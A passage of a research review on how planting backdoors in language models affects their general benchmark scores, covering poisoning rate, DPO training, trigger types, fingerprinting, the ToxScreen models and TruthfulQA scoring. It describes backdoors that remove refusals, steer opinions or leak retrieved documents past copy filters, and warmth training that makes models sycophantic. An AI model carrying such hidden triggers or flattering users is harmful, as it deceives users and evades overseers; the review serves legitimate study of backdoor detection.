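Cao and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades written answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The smaller Llama fell from 6.27 to 5.68, the larger from 6.65 to 6.05, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 8.43 to 7.98. The two Llama models each lost about 9% of their original score, compared with about 4% on MMLU. The scales are not directly comparable, and 80 questions is a small sample. Still, all three models got worse at writing answers, which would have been hard to predict from the MMLU scores alone.

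### Newer architectures

The models discussed so far all write their answers from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. It learns to do this by restoring words that have been blanked out of its training text. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the trigger word where the blanks would normally go in the poisoned examples, so the model learns to turn the trigger into the attacker's text.

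One study fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct with and without the backdoor, and a larger language model graded the answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 5. The clean model scored at least 4 on 85.31% of its answers and the backdoored model on 82.03%. The average grade fell from 4.43 to 4.36. The study does have a clean control, but it used only 256 test prompts, so the loss of about 3.3 points is only about one standard error. The clean model may also have answered a different number of prompts, because 85.31% of 256 is not a whole number.

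The same team trained much smaller diffusion models from scratch and measured the generative perplexity of their text, which is how improbable the text is according to GPT-2 Large's predictions. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text. After training on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the clean model scored 11.74 and the backdoored ones scored between 12.11 and 12.77. On OpenWebText, a larger collection of web pages, the clean model scored 11.24 and the backdoored ones scored between 12.28 and 13.78, an increase of up to 23%. But the backdoored models trained for only 75,000 steps, while the clean ones trained for 100,000 on WikiText-103 and 200,000 on OpenWebText, so the extra training may account for the whole gap.

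Another recent design gives a model large tables of learned values. The model looks up a few entries for each short run of words, and a gate controls how strongly they affect the rest of the computation. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *BADENGRAM* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in this memory system without changing any other weights. In a 14.2-million-parameter test model, the trigger worked 96.6% of the time and clean accuracy was 99.6%. But that model's only task is to pick one of five tools based on the first token of its input, so its clean accuracy can't show what would happen to a general assistant.

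Fogel and colleagues also attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-scale open model, by changing 0.019% of its parameters. Without the trigger, the backdoored versions complied with 0.9% of harmful requests on one test set and none on another. These figures measure leakage rather than general performance. Changing so few parameters doesn't guarantee a small drop in general performance, because ordinary inputs pass through the same memory system.

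### How large is the typical loss?

The table below gives the main results with the trigger absent. The margins include only the uncertainty from the choice of questions and are calculated as if the two scores were independent. For the Pythia and MMLU rows marked "full", the calculation also assumes that the researchers used the complete standard tests.

| Backdoored model | Comparison model | Test | Change in points | 95% margin |
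|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B (Souly and colleagues) | Clean model from the same run | Average of eight benchmarks, full | 0.0 | ±1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Souly and colleagues) | Clean control | 300 questions from three benchmarks | +16.3 | ±7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Ji and colleagues) | Base model | MMLU, full | −0.5 | ±1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Ji and colleagues) | Base model | MMLU, full | −0.1 | ±1.2 |
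| Llama-2-7b-chat (Cao and colleagues, 2023) | Base model | MMLU, 1,710 questions | −2.0 | ±3.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat (Cao and colleagues, 2023) | Base model | MMLU, 1,710 questions | −2.0 | ±3.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct (Cao and colleagues, 2026) | Clean control | 256 graded answers | −3.3 | ±6.4 |

Excluding Llama-3.1, where ordinary fine-tuning had a much larger effect than anything else, the losses range from zero to about three points, all within their margins of error. The clearest sign of a real loss is still the over-refusal backdoor in Phi-2, which scored 2.0 points lower on MMLU than an imperfect control. A competently installed backdoor probably lowers scores on tests like MMLU by zero to two points, though harsher methods can do much more damage.

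The true figure could be somewhat higher, because researchers who propose an attack want to show that it is stealthy. They may tune it until the benchmark looks good or publish the version that came out best. The models in the table are also fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to today's leading systems.

Papers on backdoors often describe a small drop as "negligible" or report "no significant difference", but the largest loss consistent with the data varies widely. Adding each margin to the observed loss gives about 1.1 points for Pythia and 1.5 for Qwen, but more than 5 for the two Llama 2 models from 2023 and nearly 10 for LLaDA. The Pythia and Qwen results are therefore evidence that backdooring did little damage to those models. The LLaDA result is consistent with either no damage or damage that users would notice.

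Running more attacks won't narrow these limits unless researchers also measure general performance. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments in *BACKDOORLLM*, including a comparison of five data-poisoning attacks on four chat models. They scored those attacks by how often the target behaviour appeared with and without the trigger, which doesn't measure general performance.

### What these benchmarks leave out

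MMLU, ARC and PIQA are multiple-choice benchmarks. Under one common scoring method, the testing software counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A backdoor could therefore cut the probability of the right answer from 90% to 40% without changing the score, as long as every other option stayed below 40%. This would damage the model's *calibration*, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Users who rely on that confidence to decide which answers to check would be worse off.

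Longer answers can fail in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks don't test. Ji and colleagues compared their method with Poison-RLHF, an earlier reinforcement-learning backdoor. Without the trigger, only 9% to 34% of the Poison-RLHF model's replies contained any text on four of their five sets of harmful prompts. The model may do better on ordinary questions, but a multiple-choice score based on the probabilities it assigns to the options could look normal even if it left every reply blank.

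In coding and agent work, small losses can also compound. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps, and a backdoor lowers the agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 98%. If the steps are independent, the share of tasks it completes falls from 82% to 67%. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, which would reduce the effect, but one early error can also ruin all the later steps. A benchmark of short questions would show only the one-point loss. To measure the loss on long tasks, researchers would have to give the same ones to the backdoored model and its clean control and count how many each completes.

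## What makes the cost larger or smaller?

A backdoor typically lowers a model's score by zero to two points, but the loss varies widely. In the experiments below, some backdoored models lose nothing on MMLU and one loses 27 points. An attacker chooses the amount of poison, the training method, the poison's text, the form of the trigger and the number of triggers. Researchers have varied all five, but seldom one at a time.

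### Poisoning rate

The clearest sign that more poisoned data does more damage comes from an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on 2,000 conversations plus a varying share of poisoned data. The trigger was a condition on the answer, by default a request to keep it short, which users can phrase in many ways. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the other made it reason or write badly.

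| Poisoning rate | MMLU, harmful-compliance backdoor | MMLU, bad-reasoning backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| 1% | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| 5% | 71.5 | 70.6 |
| 10% | 69.1 | 67.2 |

TruthfulQA hardly moved. With the bad-reasoning backdoor, its single-answer multiple-choice score went from 0.476 to 0.467, a difference of about seven questions.

The study has no clean control, but the 1% models are a fair substitute because they had almost the same ordinary training as the 10% models. MMLU was 3.2 points lower at 10% than at 1% for one backdoor and 4.8 points lower for the other. Both differences are well outside the sampling error if He and colleagues used the full test. Going from 5% to 10% poison raised the success rate of the harmful-compliance attack only from 92.9% to 94.3%, while MMLU fell by 2.4 points.

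Some of this drop may come from the test triggering the backdoor rather than from lost ability. MMLU prompts often ask for a single letter, which is a request for a short answer. If the test prompt did so here, it may have partly triggered the bad reasoning that the model was trained to produce on that cue.

Das and colleagues found almost no effect over a much wider range of rates. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat, which scored 0.46 on MMLU before any attack. Their backdoors made the model speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and they compared five ways of installing them:

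- *CBA* (Composite Backdoor Attack) requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt.
- *EmbedX* finds an internal vector that sets off the target behaviour, then ties ordinary words to it.
- *VPI* (Virtual Prompt Injection) uses the topic itself as the trigger. GPT-4 writes the biased training answers.
- *SFT* is plain supervised fine-tuning, again with the topic as the trigger, on biased answers written by Llama.
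- *DPO* also uses the topic and Llama's own text, but trains on preferences between answers.

They tried each attack at four poisoning rates, on three topics, in both directions, and with and without *concatenation*, in which the training answer is an ordinary reply followed by the biased one. That makes 48 MMLU scores per attack. The averages below come from those scores.

| Attack | Trigger | Average at 5% poison | Average at 100% poison | Lowest of 48 scores |
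|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Excluding DPO, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 100% lowered scores by about half a point on average, and only one of the 192 scores was more than 0.05 below the baseline. Das and colleagues did not test rates below 5%, so most of the drop might come from the first few percent of poisoned data. CBA and SFT were already two points down at 5%, but without a control fine-tuned on clean data, ordinary fine-tuning could explain that drop just as well.

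In the GPT-3.5-turbo results, MMLU fell by 2.4 and 3.4 points between 5% and 10% alone, so the narrower range doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies also differ in the model, the target behaviour and the training method, any of which could be responsible.

The damage may also depend on which training examples the poisoned ones replace. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on three models of about 3 billion parameters that answer questions using documents retrieved from a private collection. When the user adds a smiling-face emoji, the model outputs the documents with the letters of each word reversed, which evades filters for copied text. At the default poisoning rate of 40%, the models' scores for resemblance to reference answers were within 0.03 of the clean models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across rates from 1% to 100%, quality fell most at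 80% and 100%, especially on code. Each poisoned example in this attack replaces one that would have trained the model on the task, so at 100% the model gets no training on it. MMLU doesn't depend on that kind of training, which may be why Llama kept its score at the same rate.

### Training objective

Supervised fine-tuning makes a given answer more likely. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between them. For prompts about the chosen topic, Das and colleagues used the biased answer as the preferred one and Llama's own ordinary reply as the rejected one. Training minimises

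loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer])

The gain of an answer is the log of its probability under the model in training minus the log of its probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero as the gap between the gains grows. With a smaller constant β, the gap must be larger to reach the same loss, so the model can drift further from the original.

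Here β was 0.01, which is low. For σ to reach 0.95, β times the gap must be about 2.94, so the gap must be about 294. With β at 0.1, a common choice, a gap of about 29 would be enough. The gap can grow because the biased answer becomes more likely or because the ordinary reply becomes less likely, and making ordinary replies less likely is an obvious way to damage the model's ordinary performance.

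The worst results came from the backdoor that criticises Biden, without concatenation. Its MMLU scores were 0.21, 0.23, 0.41 and 0.19 at poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Guessing earns about 0.25, so the three models that scored below that may often have failed to give a usable answer, regardless of what they still knew. The normal-looking score at 50% suggests that the collapse was due more to unstable training than to the poisoning rate. The attack also worked without the collapse. A grading model rated the 33% and 50% models about equally negative towards Biden (0.35 and 0.32, against a baseline of 0.13), although their MMLU scores were 18 points apart.

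Without the Biden case, DPO without concatenation averaged about 0.405, still more than five points below the baseline. Concatenation raised the average to 0.43 and kept every score at 0.40 or above. Das and colleagues suggest that the shared opening helps the model pick out the target behaviour at the end. The formula gives a more specific reason. Call the ordinary reply *a* and the biased text *b*. The probability of the combined answer factors into two parts:

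log P(*a* then *b*) = log P(*a*) + log P(*b* after *a*)

Since the rejected answer is *a* alone, subtracting its gain cancels the first part. Apart from the marker that ends the answer, training then affects only whether *b* follows *a*, and no longer rewards the model for making its ordinary reply less likely. Nobody has tested this explanation. A first test could repeat the runs without concatenation, either at a higher β or with another model's replies as the rejected answers.

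Preference training itself may not explain the large loss, because the DPO and SFT runs differed in other ways. DPO used half the learning rate, three passes through the data instead of two, and batches of 16 instead of 2. SFT also trained on benign examples, whereas the description of DPO mentions preference pairs only for prompts that contain the trigger. A control trained by DPO on harmless preferences, with the same β, would show how much of the loss comes from the backdoor. The reinforcement-learning attack by Ji and colleagues had no penalty for drifting and lost only half a point on MMLU, so training without that penalty doesn't always do serious damage.

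### The text the model learns from

Of the five attacks, only VPI used training answers from GPT-4, and only VPI left MMLU at 0.46 in all 48 settings. Das and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the text. The closest comparison is SFT, which also uses supervised training and topic triggers but lowered MMLU by two or three points on average. However, Das and colleagues ran VPI with its original code and settings and SFT with their own, so gentler training could also explain VPI's result.

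The results for their larger model, Llama-2-13b-chat, are another reason for doubt. CBA, which used no GPT-4 text, matched that model's baseline MMLU score of 0.52 in all 48 settings, while SFT scored between 0.47 and 0.51. So an attack can leave MMLU unchanged without better training text. Das and colleagues also suggest, in discussing how to remove backdoors, that training on Llama's own answers reinforces the abilities it already has. If so, SFT should have caused a smaller loss than VPI, but it caused a larger one.

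He and colleagues give a different reason for using machine-written poison. They say it is more predictable and so disturbs the model less, but they didn't compare it with human-written poison, and their models lost up to 5.4 points.

Research on *fingerprinting* tests the idea about predictability much more directly. A model's owner plants harmless pairs of triggers and responses, which are technically backdoors, so that anyone who later queries a copy can recognise it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 1,024 of these pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a 16-token trigger in natural English and a single-token response.

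Earlier methods chose the response at random. Nasery and colleagues instead ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones, which together made up 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three, so the response is unusual but sensible. They also tried two safeguards. One averages the model's weights with the original model's after each training step, with the original counting for three quarters of the average. The other mixes text written by the original model into the training data. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA.

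| Planted response | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| Unusual but sensible token | 58.0 | 61.1 |

Changing only the response reduced the performance drop by 14.5 points without the safeguards and by 5.3 with them. Nasery and colleagues explain that a random response has almost no probability before training, so training must change the model a lot to make that response the most likely one. The safeguards also reduced the drop, but they made the fingerprints less durable. After further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, 97.1% of the sensible fingerprints still worked without the safeguards, compared with 77% with them.

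### Does a more effective backdoor cost more?

Stronger backdoors may do more damage, as one might expect if the damage comes from how far training moves the model. Among the topic-triggered backdoors meant to make the model more positive, Das and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between effectiveness and MMLU score, and they conclude that making a backdoor more effective reduces the model's utility.

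The negative correlation suggests the reverse, that successful backdoors kept more of their MMLU score. The paper's effectiveness score measures how *negative* the answers are, so for a positive backdoor a lower score means a more successful attack. The paper's conclusion would hold only if the score had been flipped before the calculation, which doesn't seem to have happened. The average scores it lists for the three topic-triggered attacks, with and without concatenation, have a correlation of about −0.92 when left unflipped.

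Most of the pattern comes from VPI doing best on both measures and DPO doing worst on both. The positive backdoors also barely worked: the best of them lowered the negativity score only from 0.13 to 0.10. We can therefore infer little from the correlation about backdoors that succeed, and it doesn't show that they damage general performance more.

### Kind of trigger

The MMLU scores don't show a consistent difference between word triggers and topic triggers, although Das and colleagues expected word triggers to change the model locally and topic triggers to change it more broadly. Topic triggers produced both the best results (VPI) and the worst (DPO), with word triggers in between. Word triggers may also look steadier than they are, because each of their scores is an average over twelve trigger words. If one word had lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.20, the average would have dropped by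 only two points.

Hughes and colleagues built backdoored models with many kinds of trigger, and the models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the clean controls. Hu and colleagues trained a clean model of each size through their entire pipeline, and it wrote terminal commands as well as the poisoned models did at every stage. This held whether the trigger was a file path or a rare string, and whether the poisoned documents described the target behaviour or demonstrated it. They had only one clean run per size, and their poisoning rate was low, so a difference between triggers might appear with more poison.

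In the fingerprinting study, Nasery and colleagues fixed the number of fingerprints at 1,024, kept the responses random, and varied the triggers from natural English to strings of random tokens. The random strings damaged general performance the least, presumably because they are so unlike real input that memorising them doesn't affect how the model responds to ordinary prompts. Natural English did more damage, and half-garbled text did the most. An attacker can't simply use random strings, though, because they are easy to spot and filter out.

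### Number of triggers

Nasery and colleagues found that the benchmark average dropped noticeably when they planted more than 256 fingerprints with English triggers and random responses. When the responses were sensible, they planted up to 24,576 without a significant drop. They repeated the main experiments three times, with new fingerprints each time.

They call this "harmless", which is a little generous. They chose the training settings that scored best on a small set of benchmark questions, which favours a low measured loss. On three other models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-9B, they report a relative loss of about 5%, or three points on a score of 60. A fingerprint is also a much smaller target behaviour than disparaging a politician in every answer. When they lengthened the responses to whole sentences, unrelated sentences lowered the scores considerably, while natural continuations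 of the trigger lowered them much less.

*Backdoor4Good* is a closer test of several full behaviours in one model. Its four backdoors make a model refuse unsafe requests, adopt a style, unlock restricted medical answers and state who configured it. When all four were in the same model, they mostly kept working in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the trigger for the medical answers became much less reliable in Gemma-2-9B, which shows that backdoors can interfere with one another. The paper gives no utility scores for the combined models, so it doesn't show whether four backdoors reduce utility more than one does.

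The benchmark gives utility scores for models with one backdoor each, averaged over three runs. The original models' scores appear only as lines on a chart, which makes small losses hard to judge. On one of the five tests, every model scores exactly 0.50, the same as guessing, so that test is uninformative. Qwen's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews ranges from 0.72 with the access backdoor to 0.86 with the safety one, although the text describes language-understanding scores as nearly identical across the four behaviours. The four backdoors used different training data, so either the behaviour or the data could explain the difference.

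### How strong is the evidence for each factor?

The table runs from the best-supported effect to the weakest. Its last column lists what else changed in the comparison.

| Factor | Main result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| How plausible the planted response is | 14.5 points between random and sensible responses, without safeguards | Nothing by design, but the result is for one model and one-token responses |
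| Number of triggers | Loss after 256 with random responses, little loss at 24,576 with sensible ones | The number of training examples |
| Kind of trigger | Random strings do less damage than English | Nothing by design for fingerprints; the whole attack method when comparing words with topics |
| Training objective | DPO loses up to 27 points, SFT up to 5 | Learning rate, passes, batch size and probably the benign data |
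| Poisoning rate | 3 to 5 points between 1% and 10% in one study, half a point between 5% and 100% in another | Little within each study; model, target behaviour and training method between them |
| GPT-4 as the author of the training text | No loss, against two or three points with Llama's text | Code and training settings |

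## What happens to TruthfulQA scores?

MMLU mostly tests what a model knows, while TruthfulQA also tests whether it gives a true answer when a popular falsehood is more familiar. Some backdoors change TruthfulQA scores much more than scores on knowledge tests, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. Because of how the test works, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more truthful model.

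### Questions that invite a false answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 short questions in *TruthfulQA*, which cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They wanted to elicit what they call *imitative falsehoods*, false statements that a model makes because people often write them. They began with questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on GPT-3, and removed the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing those on the model first.

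One TruthfulQA question is "Can water be turned into wine?" The true option is "No, water cannot be turned into wine." The false options are that it can, that Jesus did it, and that miracles make it possible. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so being true within a religious tradition is not enough.

There are three common ways to score a model on these questions:

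- *MC1* pairs one true option with several false ones. The model gets the question right if it gives the true option the highest probability.
- *MC2* uses all the true and false options on file for the question. The score is the true options' share of the total probability.
- *Free text* has the model write its own answer, which a person or another model then judges.

As a formula, a question's MC2 score is

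MC2 = (sum of P over true options) / (sum of P over all options)

Suppose a question has two true options with probabilities 0.03 and 0.02, and three false ones with 0.04, 0.005 and 0.005. If MC1 uses the 0.03 option as the correct answer, the model scores 0 on MC1, because a false option has 0.04. Its MC2 score is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If fine-tuning then lowers the leading false option from 0.04 to 0.025 and leaves the others unchanged, MC1 rises from 0 to 1, while MC2 rises only to 0.59.

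In free-text scoring, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% on truthfulness. They therefore also score whether each answer is informative.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a comparison. Fu and colleagues mainly studied compression, but they also scored uncompressed models in all three ways. In addition, they tried DoLa, which changes how a model computes its output probabilities without changing its weights.

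| Uncompressed model | MC1 | MC2 | Free text, % true | Free text, % informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33.5 | 52.1 | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DoLa | 37.1 | 66.5 | 64.1 | 37.6 |

The newer Llama scores five points higher than the older one on MC1 but nearly eight points lower on free-text truth. DoLa raises its MC2 score by 7.8 points but lowers its MC1 score by 1.5. So a report that a backdoor changed TruthfulQA by eight points means little unless it specifies which score.

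### Answering without reading the question

The multiple-choice versions have a further weakness because a test-taker can sometimes guess the answer from the options without knowing anything about the subject. In one question, two of the four options say that Jesus turned water into wine and that miracles allow it. If either were true, a third option, that water can be turned into wine, would also be true. Only one option is supposed to be correct, so the first two can be ruled out. A test-taker could then choose "No" over the third option because it is the odd one out.

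Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Random guessing scored about 22% on the questions he examined.

In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) revised their benchmark to offer one true and one false option, matched for length and format where possible. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, they argued that older results are probably still valid because nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the full set, whereas a model that exploited the extra options should have done worse without them. This is weak evidence, since guessing alone earns 50% with two options and far less with five or six. A model could sometimes exploit the extra options and still score higher with two.

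Evans and colleagues also point out that the trick depends on showing the model all the options at once, as many researchers now do. Under the original scoring, the model sees one option at a time, so it can't compare them.

The revised version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the revised test, showing it only the answer options. It then picked the true option 83% of the time on the other half, again without seeing the questions. The same approach scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and 87% on HellaSwag, a benchmark that backdoor researchers use to check general ability.

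A backdoored model hasn't trained on TruthfulQA's options, so it won't have learned this shortcut. But the result means that true and false options differ in wording as well as in what they claim, so any training that changes which wordings a model prefers could accidentally change its score.

### The same knowledge, a different score

Lin and colleagues showed how much a TruthfulQA score can change when a model's knowledge stays the same. They put different introductory text before the questions and left GPT-3's weights unchanged.

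| Introductory text | % true | % informative | % both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages false answers | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary trivia examples | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Encourages true answers | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

GPT-3's share of true answers varied by 46 points depending on the introduction. Replacing the ordinary introduction with the helpful one raised the share of true answers by 38 points, but raised the share that were both true and informative by only 3. Most of the gain came from GPT-3 giving more noncommittal answers.

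Fu and colleagues found something similar in newer models, which they asked to label simple statements as true or false. When they told the models to lie, many of the answers became false, but a simple classifier could still separate the true statements from the false ones using the models' internal activity. The instruction changed the models' answers without removing the information about which statements were true.

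A change in tone from fine-tuning can have the same kind of effect. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each successive word. Suppose a model begins its reply to the wine question with "No" 45% of the time and "Yes" 55% of the time, and the rest of each answer is equally likely given its first word. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "No" by 1.65, the probability of "No" rises to 57%, and the model gets the question right without having learned anything about wine.

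### The ToxScreen experiment

The largest study of how backdoors affect TruthfulQA scores is ToxScreen, a set of roughly 800 backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026. They built it mainly to test whether a defender can recover a hidden trigger, and measured utility to check that the backdoors hadn't wrecked the models.

They trained four target behaviours into six open models that already follow instructions: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3-7B.

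| Target behaviour | Training prompts | Answer with the trigger | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Harmful requests from BeaverTails, a safety dataset | A harmful reply | A refusal |
| Misclassification | The same requests, with an instruction to label each one | "safe" | "unsafe" |
| Negative sentiment | Ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset | A gloomy, over-the-top reply | A neutral reply |
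| Entity steering | Prompts that Claude wrote | Criticism of Elon Musk | A neutral reply about something else |

Each training set combined poisoned examples, paired examples without the trigger, and 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions to preserve general ability. The paired examples are meant to tie the target behaviour to the trigger. For the refusal backdoor, they show the model refusing the same kinds of harmful request when the trigger is missing.

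Hughes and colleagues varied the number of paired examples from 100 to 500 and the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%, with most models at 10%. For a model with 500 paired and 500 ordinary examples, a 10% rate means adding about 111 poisoned ones. They trained its clean control on only the 1,000 unpoisoned examples.

They then compared each backdoored model with its control on the benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA. On the first three, the scores stayed within about 2.5 points of the control for every behaviour they plotted. On TruthfulQA the gap reached 10 points. Backdoors that remove refusals lowered the score, while the negative-sentiment and entity-steering backdoors raised it.

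This is hard to see in the average over the four benchmarks. The backdoored models' average stayed within roughly 2.5 points of the controls', but a ten-point change on TruthfulQA alone would shift the average by only 2.5 points.

### How solid is the split?

Hughes and colleagues attribute changes of a few points on the other benchmarks to fine-tuning noise, but they interpret the TruthfulQA split as a sign of tampering. They may be right to treat the two differently, but they report no error bars or repeated training runs, so their case depends on the size and direction of the changes.

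The random choice of questions can't explain the largest changes. As calculated earlier, the difference between two TruthfulQA scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if Hughes and colleagues had scored all 800 models and none of the backdoors had any effect, we would expect about two differences of 7.5 points or more, and almost certainly none of 10 or more. Differences that large would be even rarer in a question-by-question comparison.

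TruthfulQA's smaller number of questions doesn't make it much noisier than the other benchmarks. WinoGrande's usual validation set has 1,267 questions, which makes its standard error only a fifth smaller than TruthfulQA's. If sampling noise caused 10-point swings on TruthfulQA, WinoGrande should show swings of about 8 points.

Training noise is harder to rule out. Scores for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models spanned 7.7 points when only the random seed changed. TruthfulQA may also be unusually sensitive to any fine-tuning. Clean instruction tuning raised Phi-2's TruthfulQA score by 10.2 points, while its MMLU score fell by one. Two clean controls that differed only in their seed might therefore be several points apart on TruthfulQA and almost level on ARC. A few extra controls per base model would have shown how large the TruthfulQA difference is.

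Random seeds wouldn't be expected to lower scores for refusal backdoors and raise them for steering backdoors, which is the best argument that the split is real. But this argument rests on only three averages. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, both steering behaviours would have moved in the opposite direction to the refusal behaviour one time in four. The split would be much more convincing if it held in each of the six base models separately. Hughes and colleagues plot the individual models, but they don't report how many scores rose and how many fell.

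The controls also complicate the comparison. Each was trained on up to a tenth less data than its backdoored counterpart, but this gap is small and the same for all the behaviours, so it can't by itself explain changes in opposite directions. The content of the controls' training data matters more. In the largest refusal mixture, half of the control's examples are refusals, which might make the model more inclined to answer "No" in general. That could raise its TruthfulQA score above the base model's. The refusal backdoor would then seem to lower the score when it had only undone a rise caused by the clean data. The base models' scores would show whether this happened, but the published comparison leaves them out.

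The paper also reports TruthfulQA "accuracy" without specifying whether it used MC1, MC2, the two-option version or free text. The Llama comparison showed that scores on these formats can move in opposite directions for the same model.

The published comparison omits the remaining behaviour, misclassification, which would have been a useful check. Misclassification models learn to output a single word and get no training in gloom or criticism. If their TruthfulQA scores also moved by ten points, a general side effect of poisoning would seem a more likely explanation than anything specific to tone.

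In a post on the forum LessWrong that accompanies the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare refusal and negative-sentiment backdoors with clean controls and report TruthfulQA changes of roughly −7.5 to +10 points. They give this range for both behaviours and don't mention a split by direction. The post agrees with the paper if scores fell in the refusal models and rose in the sentiment models. But the post could also mean that each behaviour raised the score in some models and lowered it in others, in which case readers could infer little about any single model from the paper's averages.

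In the post, Hughes and colleagues also interpret the result more cautiously. They conclude that simple fine-tuning attacks fail to confine the change in behaviour to the trigger. That conclusion requires only that TruthfulQA scores change, in either direction.

### Does tone explain it?

If the split is real, tone could be the cause, though this is a conjecture that Hughes and colleagues don't propose. The true answer to a TruthfulQA question is often a denial. For example, water doesn't turn into wine, coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model trained to be negative may be more likely to produce denials, and so score higher without any gain in factual knowledge.

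Training a model to comply with requests it would once have refused could instead lower its score, because the model may become less inclined to reject a question's false premise. One TruthfulQA question asks for a reasonable defence against someone you suspect of being a vampire. The true answer is that you don't need one, because vampires aren't real, but GPT-3 suggested inviting the suspect in and staking them.

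The second half of this fits an earlier result, in which activating Song and colleagues' harmful-compliance backdoor lowered Llama-3.2-3B's TruthfulQA score by about 11 points. But that result comes from one model, and training on harmful replies could also make a model less truthful for reasons unrelated to compliance.

The closest test of tone itself doesn't involve a backdoor. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and had them answer questions in free text.

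The error rate on TruthfulQA rose by 8.4 percentage points on average. MMLU scores held steady in four of the five models, but the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points. Scores on a test of school mathematics held steady in all five. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a general loss of caution doesn't explain the errors.

The warm models' mistakes often look like a reluctance to contradict the user. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the published study, reports that most models dismiss the coughing myth, but a warm one began by calling coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". Warm models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer that the user suggested, much as the capital-city model accepts Quito. When the user stated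 a false belief, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

So training in tone alone can shift TruthfulQA scores by about as much as the ToxScreen backdoors did, in models whose MMLU scores barely change. The shift may not come specifically from TruthfulQA's myths, because errors also rose by 8.6 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 4.9 points on ordinary trivia, and neither depends much on contradicting popular beliefs. Training for warmth seems to have made free-text answers less accurate in general. MMLU scores may have changed less partly because models pick an answer on that test instead of writing one.

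Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on a cold version of the same replies, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Less warmth did not reliably make them more accurate. On questions without added emotional context or false beliefs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy over all four question sets rose from 78.3% to 85.4%, but Qwen-32B's fell from 82.6% to 81.4%. Instructing the models to be warm, with no training, lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.1 points and raised Llama's by 4.4.

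Coldness also differs from the doom-laden negativity in ToxScreen. These results make it plausible that tone affects TruthfulQA scores, but they are stronger evidence that agreeableness lowers scores than that negativity raises them.

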